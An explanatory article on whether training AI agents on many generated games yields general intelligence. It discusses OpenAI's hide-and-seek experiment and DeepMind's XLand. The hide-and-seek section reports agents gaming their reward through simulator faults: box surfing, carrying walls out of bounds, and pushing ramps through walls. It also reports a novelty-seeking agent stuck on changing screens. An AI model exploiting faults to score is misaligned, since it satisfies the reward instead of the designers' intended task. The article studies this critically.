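# Open-ended play and general intelligence: what training AI agents on many games has and has not shown

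## The claim, the objection and what "general" could mean

Open-ended play is a way of training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on a continuing supply of new games or challenges, so that they always have more to learn. It grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI behind programs that beat the best players of chess and Go. Those programs could play only the games they had trained on, a limit that researchers hope open-ended play will overcome. In July 2021 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, reported agents that could handle games they had not trained on, as long as those games came from the same large family as the training games. Researchers still disagree about whether such results are progress toward general intelligence, the ability to pursue many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings.

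### How a game-playing agent learns

Reinforcement learning divides a problem into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else, including the agent's body if it has one. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, a single number that measures progress towards the goal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes this scheme and gives the agent's objective as collecting as much reward as possible over time.

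An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In modern game-playing agents, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the agent plays randomly at first. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights step by step to make actions that led to reward more likely. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, received a reward of 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and learned openings, tactics and endgames from that signal alone.

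Yet AlphaZero had to train separately for each of its games, as DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) pointed out, and the same held for the laboratory's agents for Atari games and StarCraft II. The reason lies in what training rewards. If the rules never vary, the network gains nothing by checking which rules are in force, and its weights come to fit one set of rules as though no other existed. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, describe a chess game in which the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop. Everything the agent has learned about good moves and strong positions rested on the old rook, so it would need extensive retraining. (This is a thought experiment; they did not run the test.)

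An agent can fail even when the rules of its game don't change. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the team video game Dota 2. It beat top professionals, though only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

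### What DeepMind claimed in 2021

DeepMind responded by varying the games themselves. Its post of 27 July 2021 introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates billions of games. The post reported that agents trained there succeeded at games they had not trained on, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. It called this "an important step toward creating more general agents", which was a claim about where the work might lead. Its last paragraph made a narrower claim, that the agents were starting to be generally capable "within this task space". A task space is the set of all tasks that a given generator can produce, so the measured result concerned games of the kind XLand generates.

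Press coverage blurred the difference between "more general" agents and a "path to general AI". Freethink's *DeepMind's virtual playground suggests path to general AI* opened by calling general AI the field's holy grail and quoted the sentence about an important step, but left out the words "within this task space". Further down, it did say that the agents were not general AI and that the research had not yet been peer reviewed. The headline is still a much stronger claim than DeepMind's wording. Any widening of an agent's range makes it "more general", but this is a "path to general AI" only if more widening of the same sort eventually produces general AI, and the 2021 results gave no direct evidence on whether it would.

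### Four levels of generality

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several achievements. Consider an agent trained to fetch coloured objects. Its task generator, the program that produces its training tasks, builds a room with a random layout, scatters cubes and spheres in red, blue, green and yellow, and writes an instruction such as "bring the red cube". The designers keep one instruction, "bring the yellow sphere", out of training and save it for testing, which makes it a held-out task. Four different tests of this agent could each claim to measure generality:

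1. New instances of trained tasks. The agent must bring the red cube in a room with an unfamiliar layout.
2. New tasks from the same generator. The agent must bring the yellow sphere.
3. Tasks the generator cannot produce. The red cube is inside a locked box and the key lies in a corner; the generator has no boxes, locks or keys.
4. Learning in a different domain. The agent must learn a card game, and the testers ask whether its practice at fetching lets it learn faster than an untrained network.

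An agent can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Suppose the network has linked each of the seven trained instructions, as a whole, to a separate visual pattern. The agent can handle new rooms, but it fails at level two because "yellow sphere" matches none of the seven patterns, even though it has fetched yellow cubes and red spheres many times.

A better network treats colour and shape separately and brings the yellow sphere on the first attempt. But every training task was solved the same way, by finding the object that fits the description, walking up to it and taking it. At the locked box, this agent may just push against the lid, because no training task rewarded it for walking away from the target. If training did reward trying things out when the direct approach failed, the agent may find the key by chance and pass at level three. Even then, a card game has no room to walk through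 and nothing to push. Its observations and actions share so little with fetching that the trained weights may not help the agent learn the game, and may even slow its learning.

Testers can measure zero-shot performance at the first three levels, meaning the agent attempts the new task without further training or practice on it. The fourth level concerns transfer, which is the effect of training on one set of tasks on performance in another. Testing transfer requires a control in which the same network, without the earlier training, gets the same amount of practice at cards. Researchers call transfer "near" when the two sets of tasks are alike and "far" when they are not.

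Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had drawn up a similar scale. Local generalization means handling new examples from a known distribution after training on a dense sample of it. Broad generalization covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Extreme generalization extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, and Chollet knew of no example outside biology. On this scale, the unfamiliar room clearly requires only local generalization, the locked box requires something broader, and the card game is towards the extreme end.

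Level two, which includes DeepMind's result, is hard to classify. Chollet classed tests on unseen levels of a video game as local if a program generates the levels, because developers can use the program to produce as much training data as they like. By that reasoning, a test on a held-out game from a game generator is also local, however odd the game looks to a human player. DeepMind would reply that a new game with a new goal is a larger change than a new level of an old game. That is surely right, but the size of the change depends on what the generator varies.

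### The case for the claim

DeepMind's researchers had a theoretical reason to expect this work to produce more than agents that could play more games. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger still needs to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead rivals about them. Even a trivial reward could require many abilities. An agent that earned a point for each round pebble would do better if it understood tides, used tools and persuaded people to help, and it might do best by founding a company to collect pebbles.

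The argument then extends from squirrels to machines. In a rich enough environment, an agent needs many abilities to earn high reward, so one that can keep improving its reward must in time acquire whatever abilities the environment repeatedly requires. A powerful enough learner there should end up with most or all of the abilities that people call intelligence. Generalization would be among them, because an animal that eats fruit meets a new tree every day and has to use what it learned from the old ones.

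The claim depends heavily on what counts as "rich enough". The fetching agent never needs a key in its rooms, so no amount of reward there will teach it to use one. Silver and colleagues mean a single world comparable to the natural one, whose situations do not come "parcelled neatly" into separate tasks, whereas open-ended play supplies variety in separate, generated pieces. Their hypothesis therefore supports the 2021 claim only to the extent that the pieces together pose challenges like those of such a world. They also concede that Go and Atari are far narrower than anything an animal faces, and they give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. In his reply, *Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021), Herbert Roitblat objected that the thesis was so vague that it was nearly meaningless, and that it relied on repetition instead of specific evidence. The charge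 has some force, because if an agent fails to become intelligent, a defender can always answer that the environment was too poor or the algorithm too weak.

A later paper from the same laboratory, by then called Google DeepMind, made the idea of endless novelty precise. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be anything from aircraft designs to successive versions of a game-playing agent. An observer watches the sequence and tries to predict what comes next. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

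- Novelty: for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at any point, something harder to predict always lies ahead.
- Learnability: for every T, and any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the sequence always helps.

Each condition excludes cases that meet the other. A television showing random static is learnable until the observer grasps that every pattern is equally likely, after which it offers nothing new. A television that jumps between unrelated channels may keep surprising the observer, but past channels don't help predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of ever better aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from it, and an alien with vastly superior knowledge would find nothing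 new in it.

Hughes and colleagues argue from this definition that a superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. Such a system would by definition do a wide range of things that no human can match, so it would have to keep discovering solutions that are new to humans, and a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to teach it how. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that open-endedness is necessary for superhuman intelligence, not that it is sufficient. Their own example of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, is a counterexample to sufficiency. It kept producing strategies that human experts found both new and instructive, which makes it open-ended for them, but it played only Go. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that the novelty of AdA, a successor to the 2021 agents, began to level off after about a month of training because both the task space and the network were too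 limited. The fetching agent would reach that point much sooner, because its behavior would stop being new once it could bring any object from any room. They recommend combining open-ended training with foundation models, large networks that already hold a broad store of human knowledge, so that the breadth comes from a source other than play.

### Skill and the price of skill

Two years before XLand, Chollet objected to the whole practice of judging AI by its scores in games. He argued that skill at a task is little evidence of intelligence unless one knows how much experience and built-in knowledge the system needed to acquire it. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains, over some range of tasks, from a given amount of each.

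Take two fetching agents that each bring the right object in 90 of 100 test rooms. Agent A practised for a thousand rounds and agent B for a billion. A table of scores shows a tie. In Chollet's measure each task contributes, in outline,

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty is how much the test requires beyond what a perfect solution to the training tasks, together with the system's initial design, would already provide. Priors are the share of the solution present in the system before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system takes in during training, so extra rounds do not count against a fast learner that has nothing left to learn from them. In an invented example, agents A and B both have values of 0.9 for skill, 0.5 for difficulty and 0.1 for priors, but experience is 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B. Agent A then scores 0.45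 ÷ 0.2 = 2.25 and agent B scores 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5. The complete formula weights each task by its value and averages over tasks and courses of training. It measures information by the length of the shortest program that would do the job, which nobody can compute in general, so any practical test has to approximate it.

Developers can therefore produce skill either by building in the answers or by supplying more data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores past situations with a good action for each and treats a new situation like the nearest stored one. The table barely generalizes, but with unlimited data it could master any video game. The objection applies especially strongly to open-ended play because a task generator can supply unlimited data. An agent might pass held-out tests because its training covered the task space so densely that every test closely resembled a training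 task. Chollet also did not think a longer list of test games would help if developers knew the games in advance and could prepare for them.

Chollet's formula allows a reply to this objection. Humans also start with priors, which evolution gave them. One could likewise treat all of an agent's play as its evolution and measure only how quickly the trained agent then learns something new. The formula would count the earlier training as priors, but would include only the information relevant to the new task. An agent that had picked up a general way of learning would learn a truly unfamiliar task faster than one that had only memorised its task space, and so would score higher.

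Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are based on the definition, may only measure aptitude for puzzles of that kind. Chollet himself did not claim to give the one true definition. His objection to game scores holds even if the definition is wrong, because a score reported without the training and prior knowledge behind it doesn't show how the agent achieved it.

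### Whether a step is a step towards anything

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions the metaphor of a step towards general intelligence, listing it among four fallacies that breed overconfidence in the field. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as a first step, then IBM's question-answering system Watson, then the language model GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called this the first-step fallacy, the assumption that all work on machine intelligence lies on a single continuum ending in general intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

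Mitchell, like Dreyfus, sees common sense as the recurring obstacle on the supposed continuum. By this she means the basic grasp of space, time, causality, objects and other agents that infants seem to have, along with the ability to form abstractions and draw analogies. She also warns against describing programs in words borrowed from the human mind, which can make an ability sound wider than tests have shown. DeepMind used such words in its post about three months after her paper, describing the agents as "aware of the basics of their bodies" and as understanding the structure of their games, though it also admitted that much of their behaviour looked accidental.

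Her argument shows that "more general than before" and "closer to general intelligence" are separate claims, and that the second needs its own support. It does not show that open-ended play leads nowhere. It also fits Deep Blue better than XLand. Deep Blue got better at a single game, whereas the 2021 agents learned to play a wider range of games, and range is at least part of what "general" means. GPT-3 has turned out to be an unlucky example, since its successors can do a far wider range of work. A claimed first step may be a real one, but it is hard to tell at the time.

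### What each side would accept as evidence

For Silver, Hughes and their colleagues, the approach is working if richer environments and larger networks keep producing new abilities and the agent succeeds zero-shot at more and more held-out tasks. A plateau that persisted after researchers had enlarged both the environment and the network would count against it. Level-two results are therefore important evidence on this view, especially when they are part of a trend.

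Chollet asks for a different experiment, in which the test tasks must be new to the developers as well as to the system. This excludes anything drawn from the training generator. The testers choose a level of skill that both machines and people can reach, state what prior knowledge each has, and compare how much experience each needs to reach that level. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark made of unfamiliar games, follows this approach. Mitchell proposes no test and lists how to assess progress towards general intelligence as an open question. But her remarks on learning suggest that she would be impressed by a system that had learned something in the human sense, so that it could use it in different contexts, and whose score did not depend on accidental regularities in the test.

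Samothrakis and colleagues proposed an experiment with games based on demands of this kind. An agent trained on ordinary chess would first play variants, such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, or chess on a board of another size. It would then play poker and backgammon, with five to ten demonstration games to learn from and no model of the rules to search through. The chess variants correspond roughly to level two, since a generator that randomised chess could produce them. Such a generator could not produce poker or backgammon. An agent that learned them from ten demonstrations because of its training in chess would meet both Chollet's demand for efficiency and Mitchell's demand for transfer.

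## Hide-and-seek: skills that emerged from one competitive game

Two years before XLand, OpenAI ran a more modest test of transfer. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the agents learned to build shelters and climb ramps, although the researchers rewarded neither directly. The researchers then gave trained agents five other tasks in the same simulator to see how much of what they had learned they could reuse.

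### The game and its reward

Each team had one to three agents. The arena had fixed walls and rooms in a random layout, along with boxes and ramps that agents could push and lock in place. A round lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. At every later step, each hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other reward term was a penalty for straying too far from the play area.

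An agent was therefore rewarded for moving a box only if doing so changed who could see whom. The agents also did not have to interpret images, because the simulator gave each one the positions of objects and other agents as numbers, leaving out anything behind the agent or hidden by an obstacle.

### How an opponent sets new problems

Baker's team drew on an idea from DeepMind. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine someone alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge of the board, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player joins with white stones, the task becomes the game of Go, which people have played for millennia.

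A curriculum is the order and selection of an agent's training tasks. Leibo and colleagues call it an autocurriculum when the learners produce it themselves by adapting to one another. OpenAI's agents did so through self-play, in which an agent's opponents are copies of the policies in training and so improve along with it. Running away works well for a hider while the seekers only wander about. Once the seekers can chase, running works less well, and a hider that happens to block a doorway with a box scores better than one that runs, so hiders block doorways more often. The rules stay the same, but each side's new strategy changes the problem the other side has to solve. Agents try new things without any special incentive to explore, because their old strategies stop working.

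Competing agents can cycle through the same strategies instead of learning new skills. Leibo and colleagues point out that in rock-paper-scissors, each change of strategy leads to another until the players are back where they began. Agents can also forget how to beat an old strategy, which then returns. The hide-and-seek agents largely avoided this, since hiders kept building forts after they had learned to deal with ramps.

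### Six stages

Counting each round as one episode, the strategies appeared in this order:

1. Running and chasing. Hiders flee and seekers pursue them, and neither side makes use of objects.
2. Forts, after about 25 million episodes. Hiders use the preparation time to block doorways or build an enclosure from boxes.
3. Ramp use, after another 75 million. Seekers push a ramp against the fort, climb it and drop inside.
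4. Ramp defence, 10 million later. Hiders take the ramps out of reach before the seekers can move, or lock them in place.
5. Box surfing, after about 380 million in total. Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort.
6. Surf defence, after about 458 million. Hiders lock the boxes in advance as well.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), the first four stages did not surprise the team. After ramp defence, the team suspected that the agents would develop no new strategies, and nobody expected the surfing. As OpenAI explained in its post on the experiment, surfing is possible because the simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it is on the ground. A seeker standing on a box can therefore grip the box and move both of them across the floor. A real person who pulls at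 the box they are standing on goes nowhere, because the pull on the box and the push on the person cancel out.

This was one of several exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found solutions their designers had not intended, describes two others. The arena at first had no boundary, so hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. After the researchers enclosed the arena, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of play. The reward did not distinguish between clever use of a ramp and use of a fault in the physics. The first four stages would make sense in a real yard, but the last two exist only because of the quirk, so they are weaker evidence that the agents had learned how objects behave.

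### What the stages cost

In the standard set-up that Baker and colleagues used to measure training requirements, agents took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, to reach ramp defence. (The stage timings above add up to somewhat less.) A person playing one round a minute without sleep would need about 250 years to play that many. When the algorithm learned from 8,000 or 16,000 samples of experience at a time, instead of 32,000 or more, the agents never reached ramp defence within the training allowed.

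When the researchers randomised the arena less, fewer of the stages appeared. So the agents' progress depended on new problems from both the opponent and the program that varied the arena.

The agents needed so much training in large part because an agent rarely reaches the situations it needs to practise. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a game in which a player must win n rounds of rock-paper-scissors in a row and receives a reward only after the last. A player choosing at random has a 1 in 3ⁿ chance of winning every round, which is 1 in 59,049 for ten rounds. The number of samples an agent needs therefore grows like 3ⁿ if it always starts from the first round. If it practises the last round first and works backwards, the number grows only in proportion to n.

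Their algorithm applies the same principle to hide-and-seek. It often starts training from situations the agents have already visited, favouring those where their estimate of how the round will end is changing quickly or still uncertain. During the fort-building stage, for example, it often placed the hiders inside the room, near the box. The agents needed half as many samples as with ordinary self-play. The test used a simpler arena with one room, one box and one ramp, where the progression ends at ramp defence. The two sides then reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its policy alone. A single competitive game can therefore stop giving agents new problems to solve, however long its autocurriculum.

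An agent that already knows about ramps can reach the same strategies far sooner. *AgentGarten* (2026) revisited hide-and-seek with a pretrained foundation model, which played one-on-one from camera-like images, acted by writing short programs and kept written notes between rounds of five games. In the recorded run, hiders built a shelter by round 4 (within about 20 games) and seekers used a ramp by round 10 (within about 50). *AgentGarten* describes this in its abstract as a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but later cautions that the numbers do not give a direct ratio because OpenAI's agents started from random weights. In Chollet's terms, the newer agents needed little experience because they had large priors.

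### Curiosity in place of competition

Intrinsic motivation is another way to get an agent to explore without telling it what to do. It rewards the agent for encountering something new, whether or not this helps it win. Baker and colleagues tried a version that counts how often the agent has been in each state and rewards it for reaching rarely visited ones. The first trial counted only the positions of the boxes, and another counted everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. The agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose, and their use of objects became less meaningful as the range of possible states grew.

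An agent rewarded for novelty earns a reward for every new arrangement of an arena, even though most are useless. Dharna and colleagues give an example from the video game Pokémon Red. The programmer Peter Whidden rewarded an agent for each unfamiliar screen. The agent quickly left the first room but stopped in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing slightly different screens. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem in that case.

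Competition rewards a new arrangement of boxes only if it helps defeat an opponent, while a novelty reward favours any new arrangement. Based on this comparison, OpenAI argued that competition would scale better as a source of skills relevant to people. But the researchers judged the two kinds of behaviour by eye, and a fort is bound to look more purposeful to a person than scattered boxes, so they needed a test with scores.

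### Five tasks outside the game

The test suite consisted of five tasks that used the same kinds of objects, observations and actions as hide-and-seek. The researchers fine-tuned a network that had been trained on the game on each task. They also trained two comparison agents on the tasks, one pretrained with count-based intrinsic motivation and one that started from random weights.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
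|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Stay in one spot, watch boxes move out of sight to the left or right, and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than intrinsic motivation |
| Lock and return | Find a box among several rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it must discover, using ramps to get between rooms without doors | Slightly better than both comparisons |
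| Construction from blueprint | Move a box onto each of one to four target sites | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a fixed cylinder with boxes | Same final score as starting from random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

The lead on three of the five tasks is a real but small sign of transfer. OpenAI conceded that hide-and-seek training "does not drastically improve performance or convergence time". The last row shows this limit most clearly. Hiders had spent hundreds of millions of rounds enclosing themselves with boxes, yet a network that had never seen a box learned to enclose a cylinder at least as well.

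These tasks go beyond level two of the four-level scale, because the hide-and-seek generator could not produce them. They do not test level three zero-shot, since the agents had further training. The agent's body, the objects and the physics stayed the same, so this is near transfer, where one would expect past practice to help most.

### Why the skills did not carry over

Baker and colleagues blamed representations that were "entangled" and hard to fine-tune. A person who can build a fort can pick a spot, move a box there precisely, and notice that a gap remains. That person can also move boxes without using the other two skills, for instance to tidy a room. Hide-and-seek did not require the network to learn these skills separately. The network's weights may instead tie moving the box to the whole situation in which it earned reward, with seekers frozen at the start of a round and an open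 doorway nearby. The cylinder task has no seekers, so that situation never arises. Fine-tuning then has to separate the useful part from the rest, and since the same weights serve many purposes, an adjustment that helps with one may damage another. The fetching agent that linked each whole instruction to a separate visual pattern had a similar fault.

The researchers also conjectured that the three successes came from reusing features, such as ways of encoding where things are, whereas the other two tasks would have required reusing skills. Both ideas fit the scores, but the scores cannot confirm them. The method may also have contributed to the results, because the team reset the last layer of each network before fine-tuning. That layer helps turn the network's internal signals into actions, so the hide-and-seek agent had to relearn at least part of its old behaviour before it could apply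 it.

The six stages are still remarkable as the product of such a simple reward, but they are a poor guide to what the agents could do elsewhere. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, described to Quanta Magazine a choice between fitting an agent to one niche, as evolution does, and giving it the ability of humans and higher animals to deal with situations they have never experienced. The transfer results suggest that the hide-and-seek agents were fitted to one niche. Baker told the magazine that the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient".

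OpenAI expected more diverse environments to help, because agents that had to use a skill in many contexts should learn a more general representation of it. In XLand, DeepMind varied the games as well as the arena, and left hide-and-seek out of training so it could serve as one of the tests.

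## XLand: one agent trained on 700,000 generated games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) reports that DeepMind's final XLand agent earned at least some reward on every generated test task that the researchers considered possible for a human. How general that makes the agent depends on how XLand builds its games and how the researchers scored the agent.

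### Worlds, games and co-players

Each task in XLand combines a world, a game and co-players. The world is the physical scene at the start of a round. A program arranges floor tiles at up to six heights, connects the levels with ramps and encloses everything in four walls. It then places cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow, and gives each player a starting position and a gadget. One type freezes an object for five seconds. The other removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to where it began the round. Even a nine-by-nine grid of tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

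Each player has a goal that the other players cannot see. A round lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes at normal speed. A player earns 1 point for each step at which its goal is met, so the maximum score is 900.

Co-players, the policies that control the other players, can change what an agent has to do even if the world and the goals stay the same. Suppose the agent must hold either a purple sphere or a yellow one. If a co-player grabs the purple sphere and runs, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player tags the agent on sight, the agent may first have to hide or tag the co-player before being tagged.

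The agent receives a first-person image, a signal showing whether it is holding something, and its own goal. It does not receive its reward during play, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded.

### From a goal to a reward

XLand builds goals from predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the current state of the world. The four relations are near (within one metre), on, see and hold. Combining these with the objects, players and floor colours gives 212 predicates. A goal joins predicates with "and" to form an option, and may join several options with "or".

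Stooke and colleagues give the example of a player that must hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or else be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. This goal uses four predicates:

- φ₁: hold(me, purple sphere)
- φ₂: near(me, yellow sphere)
- φ₃: see(me, opponent)
- φ₄: not hold(opponent, yellow sphere)

The goal is (φ₁ and φ₂) or (φ₂ and φ₃ and φ₄), and the reward at each time step is

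r = max[ min(φ₁, φ₂), min(φ₂, φ₃, φ₄) ].

Each minimum equals 1 only if every predicate in that option is true, and the maximum equals 1 if at least one minimum does. Suppose the agent is near the yellow sphere and looking at its opponent, and neither is holding anything. Then φ₁ = 0 and the other three predicates equal 1, so the first option gives 0, the second gives 1, and the agent earns a point. If the opponent picks up the yellow sphere, φ₄ drops to 0 and the agent stops earning points. The agent can start earning them again by picking up a purple sphere while staying near the yellow one, which satisfies the first option.

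The language can also describe familiar games. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent) and the hider's is not see(opponent, me). A goal can have up to three options of three predicates each, drawn from about 200 predicates, and the researchers calculate that this allows more than 10¹⁸ goals and 10³⁷ two-player games. But each goal describes a single moment, so the language cannot express "touch the cube first and then the sphere" or "visit the red floor three times".

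### How the agents trained

An agent learns little from a task that it always solves or never solves, and most tasks in so large a space are of one kind or the other. The researchers therefore filtered the tasks. For each proposed task, the system played ten rounds with the agent and ten with a policy that acted at random, then kept the task only if it met three conditions:

- The agent did not already do well, for example by scoring above 450 in any round.
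- The agent reliably beat the random policy, for example by at least 2 points in all ten rounds.
- The random policy did badly, for example by scoring below 5 on average.

As the agents improved, the tasks that passed the filter had stronger co-players, more competitive games, and goals with fewer options. The researchers had not set a preference for any of these changes.

The best thresholds for the filter also change during training, because a task that is too hard for an agent at first may suit it later. Stooke and colleagues therefore trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, the system replaced the weaker agent's weights and thresholds with copies of the stronger one's, then altered the copied thresholds slightly.

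There were five generations of such populations. The best agent of each generation became the teacher of the next, whose agents learned to imitate it (a method called distillation) while also learning from reward. Former teachers also joined the pool of co-players, so later generations had better opponents.

The first two generations of agents trained with a different reward, called self reward-play. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that moves an object may lose points it was already earning, which discourages it from touching anything. Self reward-play rewards the agent for making its goal true, then false, then true again. An agent told to put a purple sphere near a yellow cube would bring them together, separate them and bring them together again. This resembles the novelty reward that left OpenAI's agents moving boxes around aimlessly, except that it counts only changes that affect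 a goal. But it does not reward an agent for keeping its goal satisfied, so the researchers returned to the ordinary reward for the last three generations.

The researchers also designed the agent's network around the structure of XLand's goals. If a goal has several options, the whole goal is worth at least as much as the best option, because a player can pursue that option and ignore the rest. The network estimates the reward the agent can expect from the whole goal and from each option. When the estimate for an option is higher than the one for the whole goal, the network switches its attention to that option.

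In one recorded round, the agent had three options and first set out to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. About two and a half seconds in, it saw a yellow sphere. Its estimate for another option, putting the pyramid near a yellow sphere, rose sharply, and it took the pyramid there instead.

### How the researchers kept score

A raw score in XLand means little by itself. An agent that starts next to its target might earn almost 900 points by standing still, while 200 could be excellent in a maze with a strong opponent. Nobody knows the best possible score for most games, so the researchers compared each agent with the best that known agents could achieve. For each goal, they looked for the strongest mixture of these agents, meaning a policy that picks one of them at random with fixed probabilities. An agent's normalised score is its score divided by the mixture's. If the mixture earns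 400 points and the agent earns 300, its normalised score is 75%.

The researchers then sorted the normalised scores from lowest to highest. A value of 82% at the 10th percentile means the agent scored at least 82% on nine tenths of the games. One agent ranked above another only if it did at least as well at every percentile from 0 to 50 and better at one or more. The ranking ignored the top half of the scores, so an agent could not make up for failing at most games by excelling at a few.

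They also measured participation, the share of tasks on which an agent earned any reward. The test set paired 1,678 combinations of a world and a game with seven co-players each, for 11,746 tasks.

| Measure on the test set | Best agent after generation 2 | Final agent, generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

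(The chart in DeepMind's post has slightly lower final values, 94% for participation and 110% for the median.)

The table shows that agents could already earn some reward on almost every task after the second generation, so the later generations gained mostly in competence. Each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. That is about 845 years of play at normal speed, not counting the four earlier generations' training.

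The median of 112% does not show how close the agent came to the best possible play, or to what a person would do. Scores on the test set were normalised against a fixed group of agents, many of which had trained on simpler versions of the tasks, and the final agent beat them on more than half the games. If the best mixture of those agents earned only 10 points in a game, an agent that earned 11 would have a normalised score of 110% while missing most of the 900 points.

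Participation is an even weaker standard because it requires only one point. An agent that briefly reaches its target by accident counts the same as one that stays there for the whole round. The 100% figure that DeepMind emphasised also excludes the roughly 5% of tasks on which the agent never scored. Stooke and colleagues examined these tasks and concluded that even a human could not have solved them. Most required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics fault had put the target out of reach.

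On 42 tasks that the researchers designed by hand, the final agent averaged 585 points. No policy could average more than 900, so the agent earned at least 65% of the highest possible score. This result is firmer because it doesn't depend on comparison with other agents, and it is still respectable.

### What each part of the method contributed

The team tested which parts of the method mattered by removing some of them, training again for 20 billion steps, and comparing scores at the 10th percentile. Replacing the evolving population with eight separate agents lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. When the team also swapped the goal-attention network for a simpler one, the score fell by about another 30%. Removing the task filter while keeping everything else lowered it by about 65%.

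The filter was important from the start. New agents trained with both the filter and self reward-play earned some reward on 84% of the test tasks after 16 billion steps, while those trained with neither learned no meaningful policy. To become capable, an agent needed a steady supply of games at the edge of its ability, not just a vast number of available games.

The drop in performance with the simpler network matters for a different reason. Chollet's measure of intelligence discounts skill that developers build in, and here they built part of the logic of the word "or" into the agent's network. Because the network already represents a goal as a set of alternatives, the agent does not have to learn from experience that it can pursue one and drop the others. This prior is modest compared with the rules of a game, but it fits the test exactly because every test goal has the same logical form.

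### New games from the same generator

Most of the results concern level two of the four-level scale, new tasks from the same generator. The agent had not trained on the test games, and 700,000 games are a tiny fraction of 10³⁷, so it cannot have succeeded by memorising whole games. Like the better of the two fetching agents, it must have learned parts that it could combine.

But the agent had plenty of practice with those parts. Even if each training game had used only one predicate, each predicate would have appeared in about 3,300 games on average. Chollet's objection about densely covered task spaces therefore doesn't apply to whole XLand games, but it nearly applies to the relations, objects and colours that make them up. So the test set measures whether an agent can recombine familiar parts, and this agent did that well.

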